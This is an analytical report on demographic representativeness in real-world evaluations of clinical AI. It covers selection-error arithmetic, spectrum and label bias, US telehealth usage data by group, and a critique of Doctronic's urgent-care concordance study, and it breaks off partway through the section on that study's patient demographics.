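# Do telehealth patients represent the people medical AI will serve? Demographic composition in real-world evaluations of clinical AI

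## How the mix of patients shapes a study's result

Clinical AI is software that does part of a clinician's work, such as taking a history, suggesting a diagnosis or proposing a treatment. A good deal of the evidence about how well it works comes from telehealth, which is care given at a distance by video, telephone or text. Online clinics are convenient places to test it because much of each visit may already exist as typed text that a developer can feed to a model. But these clinics see particular kinds of patients with particular complaints, and the companies and hospitals that run the tests often want to draw conclusions about a far wider public. How far those conclusions hold depends partly on fairly simple arithmetic and partly on facts about the patients that are much harder to get.

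In a retrospective evaluation, a common study design, researchers give the AI the information that patients supplied in past visits and compare its answers with a reference standard. The reference standard is whatever the study treats as the right answer, often the clinician's diagnosis and sometimes a later test result. The researchers then publish one headline figure, for example that the AI's diagnosis matched the clinician's in 85% of visits. This figure measures concordance, meaning agreement between the AI and a clinician, but not correctness, because they can agree on a wrong diagnosis.

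A service's patient flow is the people who arrive in the ordinary course of its work. The cohort is the patients or visits that researchers analyse. It is usually smaller than the patient flow, because researchers may leave out children, incomplete records, or complaints that the AI does not handle. The target population is the group of people to whom the result is meant to apply. Representativeness is how closely the cohort matches a stated target population on the characteristics that affect the result, and generalisation is whether a result from one cohort holds in another population. The target population needs to be stated because a cohort can represent one population but not another. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, a primer for dental researchers, gives the example of gum-disease patients from a specialist clinic, who do not represent all adults. They might still represent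 the clinic's future patients well.

### Three target populations

People making claims about telehealth AI can easily switch between three target populations without noticing. A study's results generalize most easily to the service's current users, because nearly the same people use it from one year to the next. The main concerns are therefore the visits that the researchers excluded and any change in the users since the study.

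An online clinic's cohort contains only patients who chose to go online, while many other patients in a health system or state see clinicians in person or go to an emergency department. The reasons for choosing online care, such as a minor complaint, ease with typing, or fluent English, may well affect how the AI performs.

Advocates of clinical AI who talk about widening access often have in mind people who now have no doctor. Retrospective studies represent these people worst of all. *A narrative review on the validity of electronic health record-based research* points out that a patient's details enter a health record only after the patient has registered and come for a visit, and that geography, money and social circumstances all affect who does that. Some people without a regular doctor do appear in the data because they use online clinics, but they are the ones who found the service,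 could use it and could pay for it. Someone who has put off care for five years, and would arrive with five years of untreated illness, has no visit for researchers to study.

### The headline figure is a weighted average

An AI's overall accuracy is the average of its accuracies in each group of patients, weighted by the size of each group:

$$\text{overall accuracy} = \sum_{g} (\text{share of group } g) \times (\text{accuracy in group } g)$$

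In a hypothetical example, group A makes up 70% of the target population and group B the other 30%, but 92% of the study's patients come from group A. The AI is right for 90% of patients in group A and 75% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy | 90% | 75% | |
| Share of the target population | 70% | 30% | 85.5% |
| Share of the cohort | 92% | 8% | 88.8% |

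The study's published accuracy would be 88.8%, but the true figure is 85.5%. With only two groups, the error is the difference in group A's shares multiplied by the gap in accuracy (0.22 × 15 points = 3.3 points), so there is no error if the shares are the same or the two groups have equal accuracy.

An error of 3.3 points is not very alarming, even though the AI's accuracy differs by 15 points between the two groups. Even a cohort with nobody from group B would give 90%, which is only 4.5 points too high. A perfectly representative cohort would not reveal the gap either, because 85.5%, like 88.8%, is an average across both groups. Finding the gap requires subgroup analysis, meaning separate results for each group, and a skewed cohort causes a bigger problem there. If the cohort has 1,000 visits, only 80 come from group B. With so few, the usual 95% margin of error around the accuracy for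 group B is about 9 or 10 points either way, so the study could show only that the AI is right for somewhere between 65% and 85% of such patients.

### When a skewed cohort does no harm

The same arithmetic has a more general form, which does not require anyone to divide patients into groups. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, wrote the error of any sample average as

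$$\text{cohort mean} - \text{population mean} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\text{selection},\ \text{performance})}{\text{share selected}}$$

The covariance is calculated from two numbers for each person in the target population. Selection is 1 if the person is in the cohort and 0 if not. Performance is 1 if the AI gets, or would get, that person's case right and 0 otherwise. The covariance is the average of the two numbers' product minus the product of their averages. It is positive when the AI does better on people in the cohort than it would on people outside it.

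With the shares and accuracies above, the AI is right for 8,550 people in a target population of 10,000 and for 888 in a cohort of 1,000. The average of the product is 888/10,000, or 0.0888. The product of the averages is 0.1 × 0.855, or 0.0855. The covariance is therefore 0.0033, and dividing it by the share selected, 0.1, gives 0.033, the same 3.3 points as before. As Meng stresses, the equation's right-hand side is just its left-hand side rearranged, so it holds exactly, however the sample came about.

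If the AI is right equally often for people inside and outside the cohort, the covariance is zero and the headline figure is correct, even if the cohort's makeup is unusual. For example, a clinic whose patients are four-fifths women gives a sound overall figure if the AI does as well for men as for women and nothing else about the clinic's patients makes their cases easier or harder. Random sampling is valuable because it makes selection unrelated, except by chance, to anything that affects performance, without anyone having to know what those factors are.

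The identity also implies that a cohort can match its target population on age, sex and race and still give a misleading result. This would happen if, within each of those groups, the patients who choose a text-based clinic are the ones who describe their symptoms clearly, and the AI depends on clear descriptions. Demographic tables are fairly indirect evidence about the covariance. Nobody can calculate it from the study alone, because that would require the AI's results for people who were never in the study.

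A larger sample does not correct a skewed cohort. Meng splits the error into three factors: the correlation between selection and the value of interest, a term that depends on the fraction of the population in the sample, and the spread of the values. In the invented example, a correlation of only about 0.03 produces the whole error of 3.3 points. Meng's own case is the 2016 US presidential election, where survey data suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and reporting a vote for Donald Trump. Even with a correlation that small, answers from about 2.3 million people gave an estimate no more accurate than a random sample of about 400 would. Chiolero (2026), in *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability*, describes a survey of US Facebook users in early 2021 that drew 250,000 responses a week and overestimated COVID-19 vaccination by 17 percentage points, while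 a carefully run online panel of about 1,000 came close to the official count. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) notes that data quality, which the correlation measures, is the only one of Meng's three factors that an analyst controls. A company with half a million archived visits has very little random error but may have just as much selection error as a company with five hundred.

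The identity as written assumes that the cohort is part of the target population, so it does not directly cover applying a study from one state to patients in another. That comparison has to use each group's share of the patients and the accuracy within each group. Meng also notes that the identity describes only selection error, and only when the recorded values can be trusted. In a clinical evaluation, the recorded value marks an answer as right or wrong against the reference standard, and that mark can itself be wrong.

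### Three sources of a gap between groups

The example assumed that the AI was right for 90% of group A and 75% of group B. At least three different situations would produce those numbers.

A study's result depends partly on case mix, the proportions of different complaints, illnesses and severities in a group. Suppose the AI gets 95% of simple complaints right and 70% of complicated ones, whoever the patient is. If four in five visits from group A are simple but only one in five from group B, the AI's accuracy will be 90% for group A and 75% for group B, even though it performs identically on identical cases. The study then needs to match the complaints and severity of the patients the AI will serve, and group membership is only a proxy for these.

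Diagnostic researchers have known about this for decades and call it the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, illustrate it with a hypothetical test for bacterial infection in people with coughs and colds. One study compares 40 infected patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 people from the orthopaedic clinic. The test correctly identifies 97% of the infected people and 97% of the uninfected. Another study uses the same test in the general population, where one person in ten has an infection and many cases are borderline, and the figures fall to 72% and 92%. They fall because the hospital study left out the borderline patients, who are harder to classify. For a family doctor whose patients also have a one-in-ten chance of infection, a positive result means a 78% probability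 of infection on the hospital study's figures but 50% on the population study's.

It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses. In about a third of them, accuracy varied significantly with how common the disease was. It is also hard to guess whether accuracy would be higher or lower in telehealth. An online clinic may see more mild and early illness than a hospital does, which could make its cases easier (a simple urinary infection) or harder (a serious disease on its first day).

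The gap could also be real in the stronger sense that the AI does worse on the same illness. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), writing about medical imaging in *No Fair Lunch*, call the cause a presentation disparity, meaning that the same condition produces different signs in different groups. Some differences are biological. Breast cancer, for instance, looks different in men and women because breast density differs. Others come from the health system. If one region refers patients for ultrasound later than another, their disease will have progressed further by the time of the scan. In a text consultation, the equivalent would be patients who describe the same chest pain in different words or in a second language. Jones and colleagues argue that where presentation differs, the disease may not be equally predictable in every group, so an accuracy gap on its own does not prove that the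 model is biased. That seems right as a point about blame, but the AI's accuracy is still 75% for a patient in group B who is deciding whether to rely on it.

Finally, the reference standard may err more for some groups. Suppose the AI is right for 90% of patients in both groups, and the clinicians whose diagnoses serve as the reference standard are always right about group A but wrong about one patient in six in group B. If the AI is equally accurate on the patients the clinicians get wrong, and never gives the same wrong answer, its measured accuracy in group B will be five-sixths of 90%, or 75%. Errors in the reference standard can also hide a real gap. If the AI is right for only 75% of group B but repeats the clinicians' mistake in another 15%, its concordance with them is 90%, the same as in group A. An AI trained on clinicians' records could plausibly behave like this, and a concordance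 study could not detect it.

*Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) mentions, as causes of such errors, a less experienced radiologist at a centre that mainly serves one population and human biases that lead to more missed diagnoses in some groups. Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, measured the effect of a flawed standard directly. They used breast MRI scans with two sets of tumour outlines, one by expert radiologists and one by an automatic program. They trained a model on equal numbers of younger, middle-aged and older patients and scored it against each set. On a scale where 1 is perfect overlap, the gap between the best-served and worst-served age groups was 0.040 against the experts' outlines and 0.056 against the automatic ones, which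 made the gap look 40% larger. The automatic outlines lowered the model's score in every age group, but by nearly twice as much for the youngest patients as for the oldest. This shows that the choice of standard alone can change the apparent size of a gap, but the size of the effect here tells us little about telehealth, because outlining tumours is very different from diagnosing a sore throat over chat.

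Laboratory results don't depend on a clinician's opinion of the patient, but only some patients are tested. Diagnostic researchers have called this problem verification bias since the 1980s. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting heart attacks from heart tracings, reviews the work on it. Who gets tested depends on the patient's characteristics, the clinician's judgement and the available resources, and an evaluation restricted to tested patients can substantially misstate performance in the population where people will use the model. A telehealth study can use clinicians' diagnoses, which cover nearly everyone, or laboratory results, which are more certain but cover only people who were ill enough, or well enough insured, to be tested.

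Each of these explanations calls for a different remedy: comparing similar cases, improving the model, or having independent experts mark the answers again. A table of accuracy by group cannot show which explanation applies. Jones and colleagues make a similar point about training data. In their paired medical examples, a fair and an unfair cause of a group difference produce the same patterns in the dataset, so distinguishing them requires outside knowledge of how the data arose.

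### The dispute over whether representativeness is needed

Some epidemiologists reject the assumption, made so far in this report, that a cohort should resemble its target population. In *Why representativeness should be avoided*, Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch (2013) argued that representativeness "is not a reasonable aim for a scientific study". They observed that immunologists do not look for a representative sample of hamsters but deliberately choose very unrepresentative ones, because uniform animals make for cleaner comparisons. In their view, science seeks general statements about nature, such as whether an exposure causes a disease, and a careful comparison within an unusual group supports such a statement better than a less careful comparison within a typical one.

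The published replies mostly agreed, within limits. Elwood (2013), in *On representativeness*, pointed out that doctors routinely apply the results of randomised trials from other countries and earlier years without assuming that their own patients resemble the participants. But he called representativeness "critical" for studies meant to measure how often something occurs. Nohr and Olsen (2013), in *Epidemiologists have debated representativeness for more than 40 years*, considered the principle overrated but also accepted it for descriptive studies. The original article had also made an exception for opinion polls and public-health applications, and in the rebuttal, *When it comes to scientific inference*, Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch (2013) repeated that representative samples have a role in describing the health of specific populations.

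"The AI's diagnosis is right in 88.8% of visits" describes how often something occurs in some population. That makes it much closer to an opinion poll than to a law of nature, so a developer can't cite Rothman and colleagues as a reason to ignore who was in the cohort. The closest discussion of this case is a letter by Schooling and Jones (2014), *Is representativeness the right question?* Schooling and Jones distinguish models that predict a patient's risk from scientific models that hold across space and time. They note that a European score for fatal heart disease uses the same risk factors in different versions for high-risk and low-risk countries. In their view, such risk models are useful but need representative studies, repeated at intervals.

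Rothman's reasoning does cover other claims about clinical AI. Whether doctors make fewer mistakes when they see the AI's suggestions is a causal question, and a randomised trial among unusual patients can answer it, provided the size of the benefit does not depend much on what makes them unusual. A representative cohort is a poor way to find out whether the AI does worse for one group than for another. Critics had argued that representative samples help when effects vary. Rothman, Hatch and Gallacher (2014) replied, in *Representativeness is not helpful in studying heterogeneity of effects across subgroups*, that anyone who wants to study such variation has to design the research around the subgroups. In the invented example, a cohort of 500 patients from each group would cut the margin of error for group B from nearly 10 points to about 4. The cohort's overall figure, 82.5%, would be wrong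 for the target population, but anyone who knows the 70/30 split can correct it by reweighting, which means recalculating the result so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the target.

Sikorski, Gebharter and Osimani (2025) argue in *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms* that Rothman and colleagues conflate two purposes: estimating an effect in a particular population, and understanding how that effect changes with circumstances. A deliberately unbalanced sample serves the second purpose, but it serves the first only if the researchers also know how the relevant circumstances are distributed in the target population. Sikorski and colleagues add that, for a causal effect, a sample needs to match its target only on the factors that would alter the effect, provided the same causes operate in both. Their definition concerns causal effects, but it extends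 fairly easily to accuracy. A cohort can differ from its target in any way that doesn't affect whether the AI is right.

The argument that causal studies don't need representative samples has also weakened somewhat since 2013. Elwood offered UK Biobank, a study of half a million British volunteers, as an example of valid comparisons without representativeness, although only about 5.5% of the people invited had joined. Chiolero describes later work that reweighted the volunteers to resemble the invited population. Nearly all the associations tested between pairs of demographic variables were biased, and some changed sign. However, these associations lacked the controls that a careful causal study would use. Nohr and Olsen had also found only minor distortions in a Danish birth cohort that recruited 60% of those invited. Self-selection seems to seriously bias some studies but not others, perhaps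 partly because their participation rates differ.

Nohr and Olsen also noted that any accuracy figure, even one from a flawless random sample, is representative only of a particular time and place. When a clinic starts taking a new insurer's members or opens in a rural state, its mix of patients changes within months, and last year's cohort no longer represents its current patients.

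## Who uses telehealth and who does not

The United States has a great deal of data on who uses telehealth, but recent estimates of the share of people who use it range from 12% to 51%. Most of this variation arises because researchers counted different groups and asked different questions. These differences also explain much of the apparent conflict between findings on telehealth use by race and income.

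### Why the estimates run from 12% to 51%

In 2021, 37.0% of American adults had used telehealth in the previous 12 months, according to CDC's *Telemedicine Use Among Adults*, which draws on the federal National Health Interview Survey. *National Trends in Telehealth Utilization, 2020–2023* (Kim, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) used a different federal survey and reported 12.1% of the population for 2023. Use fell after 2021. Healthcare Dive reported from the interview survey that the share among people aged 65 and over dropped from more than 43% to nearly 31% in a single year. This decline can't fully explain the difference between the two surveys, because Kim and colleagues' figure for 2021 was also about 12%.

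How people are asked about telehealth probably matters more. Kim and colleagues used the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, whose interviewers question each household five times over two years and ask for details of every visit. Respondents to several other surveys report only once whether they had any telehealth in the past year, and people tend to include earlier visits. Kim and colleagues think their figure may be more reliable, though they add that respondents to the panel survey under-report some kinds of care. Their figure also includes children, who use telehealth less than adults do. *Percentage of Children and Adolescents Aged ≤17 Years Who Used Telemedicine* (Lucas and Wang, 2024) reports that 14.2% of children used it in 2023.

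Other sources leave out people who had no care, which raises the percentage. *Factors Affecting Patients' Use of Telehealth Services*, based on the 2022 Health Information National Trends Survey, covers only adults who saw a clinician at least once in the year. CMS's *Medicare Telehealth Trends Report* (2026) covers only people in traditional Medicare (federal insurance for people over 65 and some younger disabled people) who received a service that Medicare would also have covered by telehealth. FAIR Health's *Monthly Telehealth Regional Tracker, July 2025* counts commercially insured patients with a telehealth claim in one month. *Telehealth Use in Community Health Clinics by Ethnicity and Language* (Marino, Dinh and colleagues, 2025) counts Latino and White patients of community health centres, which mainly serve people with low incomes, over nearly five years. *Disparities in Digital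 Health Care Use in 2022* (Wakeman, Buckman and El-Toukhy, 2025) reports the highest figure. Its respondents were recruited from online survey panels, and nearly 98% had internet access.

| Source | Period | Who is in the denominator | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 2023 | Everyone outside institutions, including children | A telephone or video visit, reported visit by visit | 12.1% |
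| FAIR Health | July 2025 | Commercially insured patients | A telehealth claim that month | 14.5% |
| CMS | 2025 | Traditional Medicare patients who had an eligible service | A telehealth claim that year, including telephone | 23% |
| CDC | 2021 | Adults | Any use in the past 12 months | 37.0% |
| Marino and colleagues | 2019–2023 | Latino and White adults at community health centres | Any telephone or video visit on record | 38.7% |
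| *Factors Affecting Patients’ Use of Telehealth Services* | 2022 | Adults who had seen a clinician | Any telehealth care in the past 12 months | 45% |
| Wakeman and colleagues | 2022 | Online panel members in selected counties | Any telephone or video appointment in the past 12 months | 50.6% |

Kim and colleagues warn that their definition of telehealth, a common one, mostly misses text messaging. It therefore mostly misses typed visits, which are the most convenient for testing AI. Insurance claims data omit visits that patients pay an app for in cash, because those visits produce no claim.

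### Groups that use it more or less

For some characteristics, the sources agree well enough that the choice of denominator hardly matters. Women, for example, use telehealth more than men. In CDC's figures, 42.0% of women used it, compared with 31.7% of men. At the community health centres, women were 57% of patients but 62% of telehealth users.

Uninsured people use telehealth much less than insured people. Kim and colleagues found that uninsured people's odds of using telehealth (the number who use it divided by the number who don't) were about a third of those of privately insured people, after allowing for age, income and several other factors. Among people who were already patients at the community health centres, 18% of those who never had insurance used telehealth, compared with 45% of those who had some public insurance and no private cover.

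People with more education also use telehealth more. In *Sociodemographic Determinants of Telemedicine Uptake Among Adults in the United States*, which uses a federal health survey from 2021 to 2023, college graduates had about twice the odds of using telehealth as people who had not gone beyond high school. Rural patients use telehealth less than urban patients, although reaching them was one of its original purposes. In July 2025, 7.4% of rural patients in FAIR Health's data had a telehealth claim, compared with 14.6% of urban patients. KFF's *What to Know About Medicare Coverage of Telehealth* (2026) reports that 19% of rural and 26% of urban beneficiaries in traditional Medicare used telehealth in 2024.

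Disabled people use telehealth more than others do. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports that 36% of people who qualified for Medicare through a long-term disability used telehealth in 2024, compared with 23% of those who qualified by age. KFF suggests that disabled people may use more care of every kind, or may find a call easier than travelling. *Telehealth Use and Modality Choice Among US Adults*, an analysis of a 2022 national survey, found that disability was associated with a rate of use 22 to 24 percentage points higher, the largest association in the paper.

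The relationship between age and telehealth use is less clear. The CDC found that use rose with age in 2021. Kim and colleagues found the highest odds of use among people aged 18 to 64, but their model compares people who had the same number of medical visits. Older people generally have more visits, so they could use telehealth more overall even if they use it less than younger people with the same number of visits.

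The national profile of telehealth users is a limited guide to an online clinic's patients for two further reasons. First, HealthDay (2026) describes an analysis of visits from 2021 to 2023 in which more than 45% of mental health visits took place by telehealth, against 3.3% of all others, so telehealth users nationally are quite often psychotherapy patients. Second, telehealth mostly goes to people who already have care. In Wakeman and colleagues' survey, after adjustment for other characteristics, 56% of people who had seen a clinician in person that year had also used telehealth, compared with 25% of people who had not seen one in person.

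### Race, income and where people live

In traditional Medicare, Black and Hispanic patients use telehealth more than White patients, and poor patients use it more than others. KFF's 2024 rates are 30% for Asian and Pacific Islander patients, 29% for Hispanic patients, 26% for Black patients and 24% for White patients. Among people who also had Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, 35% used telehealth, compared with 23% of other Medicare patients. But in CDC's 2021 survey of adults of all ages, White adults used telehealth more (39.2%) than Black adults (33.1%) or Hispanic adults (32.8%).

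Marcondes, Normand and colleagues (2024), in *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Telemedicine Use*, suspected that geography explained conflicting findings like these. They analyzed claims for 14.3 million people in traditional Medicare from March 2021 to February 2022, when there were 93.3 telehealth visits per 100 people. They compared racial and ethnic groups in three steps, adjusting in the last for each person's regional healthcare market (306 in total).

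| Difference from White patients, in telehealth visits per 100 people | Black patients | Hispanic patients |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | +16.7 | +32.9 |
| Adjusted for age, sex and illnesses | −2.4 | +23.8 |
| Adjusted for region as well | −7.9 | −13.2 |

Black and Hispanic patients more often live in areas with high telehealth use, but within those areas they use it less than their White neighbours. A study of a single health system would show only the second pattern, and Marcondes and colleagues note that several such studies found lower use among Black and Hispanic patients.

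Telehealth use varied by region in a similar way in Marino and colleagues' data. Across 32 states, 41.1% of Latino patients who preferred Spanish had used telehealth, compared with 36.6% of White patients. That lead comes entirely from the West, where 51.2% of Spanish-preferring patients and 40.7% of White patients had used it. In the South, Midwest and Northeast, Spanish-preferring patients were less likely than White patients to have used telehealth, by as much as 12 percentage points in the Midwest. Among patients who did use telehealth, White patients had the highest visit rates and Spanish-preferring patients the lowest, so a cohort of visits would have a smaller share of Spanish speakers than a cohort of patients from the same clinics.

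Raw and adjusted comparisons suit different target populations. A national cohort includes people wherever they live, so the raw rates determine its makeup. If researchers want to compare one city's online clinic with that city's residents, the gap within the region is more relevant. Adjusting for education or insurance is less useful for this purpose. In *Sociodemographic Determinants of Telemedicine Uptake Among Adults in the United States*, Hispanic adults had about two-thirds the odds of using telemedicine that White adults had before adjustment, and identical odds after it. That suggests ethnicity in itself isn't the barrier, but a cohort drawn from those telehealth users would still have too few Hispanic patients.

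How representative telehealth patients are also depends on whether the target population is everyone or only people who see doctors. After all adjustments, Marcondes and colleagues found 8.5% fewer telehealth visits for Black patients and 14.1% fewer for Hispanic patients, but the gaps across all outpatient visits were larger, at 15.4% and 17.4%. Telehealth was therefore, if anything, slightly more diverse than outpatient care overall in the same region.

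Insurance helps reconcile the findings on income. Kim and colleagues found that high-income people had 35% higher odds of using telehealth than poor people, but that people with public and private insurance had the same odds. At the community health centres, patients who were always below 138% of the poverty line used telehealth more than those who were always above it (39.9% against 30.3%). Poor people with insurance seem to use telehealth about as much as anyone, and sometimes more, while people without insurance are the group most clearly missing.

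### Video and telephone

Many of these figures combine video visits with telephone calls, which have different users. *Patient characteristics and telemedicine use in the US, 2022* (Chang, Penfold and Berkman, 2024) found that among people who used telehealth, those aged 75 and over had 3.6 times the odds of having only telephone visits, people without insurance 2.8 times, and people who did not use the internet 2.1 times. It found no significant differences by race, education or income. However, *Understanding Telemedicine's “New Normal”* (Drake, Lian and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study of medical records from summer 2020, found that Black telehealth patients were 41% less likely than White patients to use video, while Hispanic patients were more likely than White patients to use it. Medicaid patients were 27% less likely to use video than commercially insured patients.

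Some of the variation in telehealth use reflects preference. In *Telehealth Modality Preferences for Video and Voice-Only Visits*, 72% of the public respondents preferred the telephone for a follow-up with a clinician they knew, but were split almost evenly over a first meeting with a new one.

The kind of telehealth a health system offers also affects who appears in its data. *Differences in Telemedicine Use for Patients With Diabetes* compared an academic health system that gave priority to video with a safety-net system (one that serves mainly poor and uninsured patients) that relied heavily on the telephone. Among 10,201 patients, older people and people from racial and ethnic minorities used telehealth less in the academic system, but not in the safety-net one. The two systems differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the telephone. But it fits the Medicare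 data, in which Black patients had 9.8 fewer video visits and 1.6 more telephone visits per 100 people than White patients, after adjustment for region. An online clinic that works only by text or video may therefore miss patients who would have used the telephone.

### Where patients drop out

*Evaluation of health equity frameworks in telehealth and digital health* (Wang, Killedar and colleagues, 2026) reviews several ways of describing unequal access. One of them, by Foley and colleagues, follows people from access to use to benefit. Dividing that path into smaller stages helps show which patients never reach a cohort and how a hospital's telehealth differs from a commercial app.

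Owning a phone is no longer the main obstacle for most people. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* (Okwei, 2026) cites a survey of lower-income communities in which 96% of adults had a smartphone. People who still lack access are often the sickest. *Telehealth Use Among Older Adults Receiving Home- and Community-Based Services* reports that, among 3,680 older adults receiving such services, 58% had internet access and 40% had ever used telehealth. Okwei also cites an estimate by Lam and colleagues that 13 million older Americans might struggle to use telehealth. The reasons included poor hearing, poor sight, and difficulties with communication or thinking as well as with technology, so providing devices to everyone would not solve the problem. Some of these people presumably manage with help from a relative.

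Hospital patients often hear about telehealth from their own clinic. In *Factors Affecting Patients' Use of Telehealth Services*, the leading reasons for accepting a telehealth visit were that the provider had recommended or required it and that it was more convenient. The leading reason for declining was a preference for being seen in person. Clinicians therefore partly determine which patients use telehealth. Patients of a commercial app have to find it themselves, through an advertisement, an employer or a search engine, which probably favours people who already look for care online.

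**Registering and paying.** A hospital's patients are already registered, whereas a new app user must first create an account. Rural patients may be no less likely than others to do this. *Video and Telephone Telehealth Use and Web-Based Patient Portal Activation* found no significant link between how rural a patient's home was and whether the patient had activated an online account, but everyone in that study had already had a telehealth visit. In the national data, uninsured people seem to drop out at the point of payment. An app with a low cash price might attract some of them, since care elsewhere could cost much more, so the national pattern may not apply to such an app.

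Language is a barrier in some telehealth services and apparently not in others. At community health centres, where Spanish speakers are a large share of patients, they used telehealth at least as much as White patients. Wakeman and colleagues found higher use among people who spoke English less than very well (58% against 49%), although that group made up only 8% of an online panel. An English-only app will lose many patients with limited English before they have a visit to record.

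*Demographic Disparities in Video Visit Telemetry* (Stein et al., 2025) examined the 47,065 video visits scheduled from September to November 2020 at UC Davis Health, a hospital system around Sacramento, California. It used software records of whether patient and clinician were connected at the same moment. The study excluded 16,069 visits because the patient cancelled or did not appear, or because the visit ran on other software. Of the remaining 30,996, 3,723 (12%) failed. Failures included calls in which the two sides never connected, calls that the clinician reported as failed, and visits that switched to the telephone after an attempt at video.

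After adjustment for other characteristics, patients aged 65 and over had twice the odds of a failed visit. Black patients had 56% higher odds than White patients, and Hispanic patients had 16% higher odds than non-Hispanic patients. Asian patients had 19% lower odds. Language made no significant difference, but the evidence is weak because primary language was missing for about 40% of the calls and was English for 97.4% of the rest. Stein and colleagues suggest that patients who spoke other languages may have chosen not to have a video visit.

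Failed calls changed the makeup of the patient group very little, despite these odds ratios. A rough calculation from the published figures gives failure rates of about 18% for patients aged 65 and over and 10% for younger ones. Older patients' share would then fall from 28.6% of attempted visits to about 27% of completed ones, and Black patients' share from 6.7% to a little over 6%. Stein and colleagues excluded more than four times as many visits as failed, and the data do not include people who never booked. UC Davis also gave patients technical support during the call and a way to test their equipment, which other services might not offer.

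### What to expect from an urgent-care app

The national figures pool hospital telehealth with commercial apps, so predictions about an app are partly guesswork. A cohort from a commercial urgent-care app will probably be about three-fifths women, mostly urban, and better educated than the public. It will probably also include fewer old and disabled people than the national telehealth figures suggest. Much of the telehealth that old and disabled people use is likely to be with clinicians they already know, for long-term illnesses and sometimes by telephone, and an urgent-care app replaces little of that. The app's patients should mostly have new, short-term complaints, with much less of the mental health care that dominates telehealth nationally.

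The racial makeup of telehealth patients is harder to predict. An app with most of its users in California could have a larger share of Hispanic patients than the country does but a smaller share than California does. It makes more sense to compare an app's patients with the populations of the states where it operates, weighting each state by its share of the app's visits.

People who consult a general-purpose AI chatbot about their health may also differ from telehealth patients. The telehealth surveys count contact with clinicians, so they do not capture chatbot conversations. Using a free chatbot requires an internet connection and the ability to describe a symptom, but no insurance, appointment or referral. It therefore removes the barrier that seems to keep uninsured people out of telehealth, but not the barriers that stop older people who are not online. If this reasoning is right,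 a telehealth cohort has too few uninsured people to represent chatbot users, and too many people who could check an answer with their doctor.

The most worrying of these imbalances for an AI's measured accuracy is the shortage of patients who have several long-term illnesses or would describe their symptoms in a second language. Their cases are plausibly harder, so an evaluation with too few of them would probably overstate the AI's accuracy. Researchers can at least check for a shortage of older patients, because almost any clinic records age. Language may well be missing from the records, since even a large hospital system had not recorded it for two calls in five.

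## Doctronic: 500 urgent-care visits and a statewide programme in Utah

Doctronic is a New York company whose chatbot asks people about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. In 2025 its researchers published a study comparing the AI with clinicians who saw the same patients by video. A few months later the company cited the study in a successful application to let the AI renew prescriptions in Utah. The patients in the study were seeking urgent care, often for a new infection, whereas the Utah programme is mainly for people on long-term medication.

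### How the AI compared with clinicians

In *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*, Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues (2025) analysed 500 consecutive urgent-care telehealth visits in the United States from the first week of March 2025. Each patient first chatted with the AI by text, typically for about eight minutes. The AI then wrote a clinical note with a history, at least four possible diagnoses and a plan for tests and treatment. A clinician received this note, saw the patient by video and wrote a separate note, which served as the reference standard.

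| Finding | Visits | Who judged |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's | 405 of 500 (81%) | GPT-4 |
| One of the AI's top four diagnoses matched | 477 of 500 (95.4%) | GPT-4 |
| The treatment plans were compatible | 496 of 500 (99.2%) | GPT-4 |
| Among 97 mismatches, the AI's note was better | 35 (36.1%) | One physician |
| The clinician's note was better | 9 (9.3%) | One physician |
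| The two diagnoses were really the same | 36 (37.1%) | One physician |
| The physician could not decide | 17 (17.5%) | One physician |

For the first three results, the researchers gave both notes to GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, without identifying which one the AI had written. A physician then reviewed the visits in which GPT-4 had found different first diagnoses. This review was not blind, because the AI's notes were so uniform that the physician soon recognised them. All the study's authors own shares in Doctronic. (The 405 matches should leave 95 mismatches rather than 97, but two visits make little difference.)

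GPT-4 was sometimes too strict in judging whether diagnoses matched. If the 36 pairs that the physician considered identical are counted as matches, agreement on the first diagnosis rises from 81% to about 88%. In one of these pairs, the clinician wrote "viral infection" and the AI wrote "viral pharyngitis", and both planned treatment for the same viral illness.

In other respects GPT-4's instructions were lenient. It was to accept two diagnoses as consistent if one was directly related to the other. The example given was leg swelling, a symptom with many harmless causes, and deep vein thrombosis, a potentially fatal clot. GPT-4 was also to accept two treatment plans when only one called for a confirming test, as long as both led to the same treatment.

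In one published example, a 41-year-old woman had a sore throat, an upset stomach and a headache. The AI's leading diagnosis was a viral infection, and it proposed amoxicillin only if a test confirmed strep throat. The clinician learned that her daughter had just been diagnosed with strep and decided to treat the woman for it. GPT-4 rated the plans compatible, although they differed on whether she should start antibiotics straight away. The 99.2% figure therefore means that the two plans rarely contradicted each other, not that the AI would have treated nearly every patient as the clinician did.

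The study's most impressive result for Doctronic is that the physician preferred the AI's note about four times as often as the clinician's. In one case, a woman had pain in her side a week after finishing antibiotics for a urinary infection. The AI suggested kidney stones or a kidney infection and proposed tests, while the clinician wrote "flank pain" and recommended ibuprofen and watching for other symptoms. The AI's answer looks better, but the physician knew which note was which, and a long, orderly note has an advantage over a terse one when completeness is among the criteria. The review also covered only disagreements, so it could not find mistakes that the AI and the clinician shared. Hayat and colleagues did not follow patients up, and they acknowledge that their findings across the whole study "show agreement, not accuracy".

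### What the study reports about its patients

Hayat and colleagues criticise earlier evaluations of medical AI for not using "demographically diverse patient flows". They call their own cohort demographically heterogeneous and write that qualitative and statistical analyses confirmed the results across demographic subgroups.

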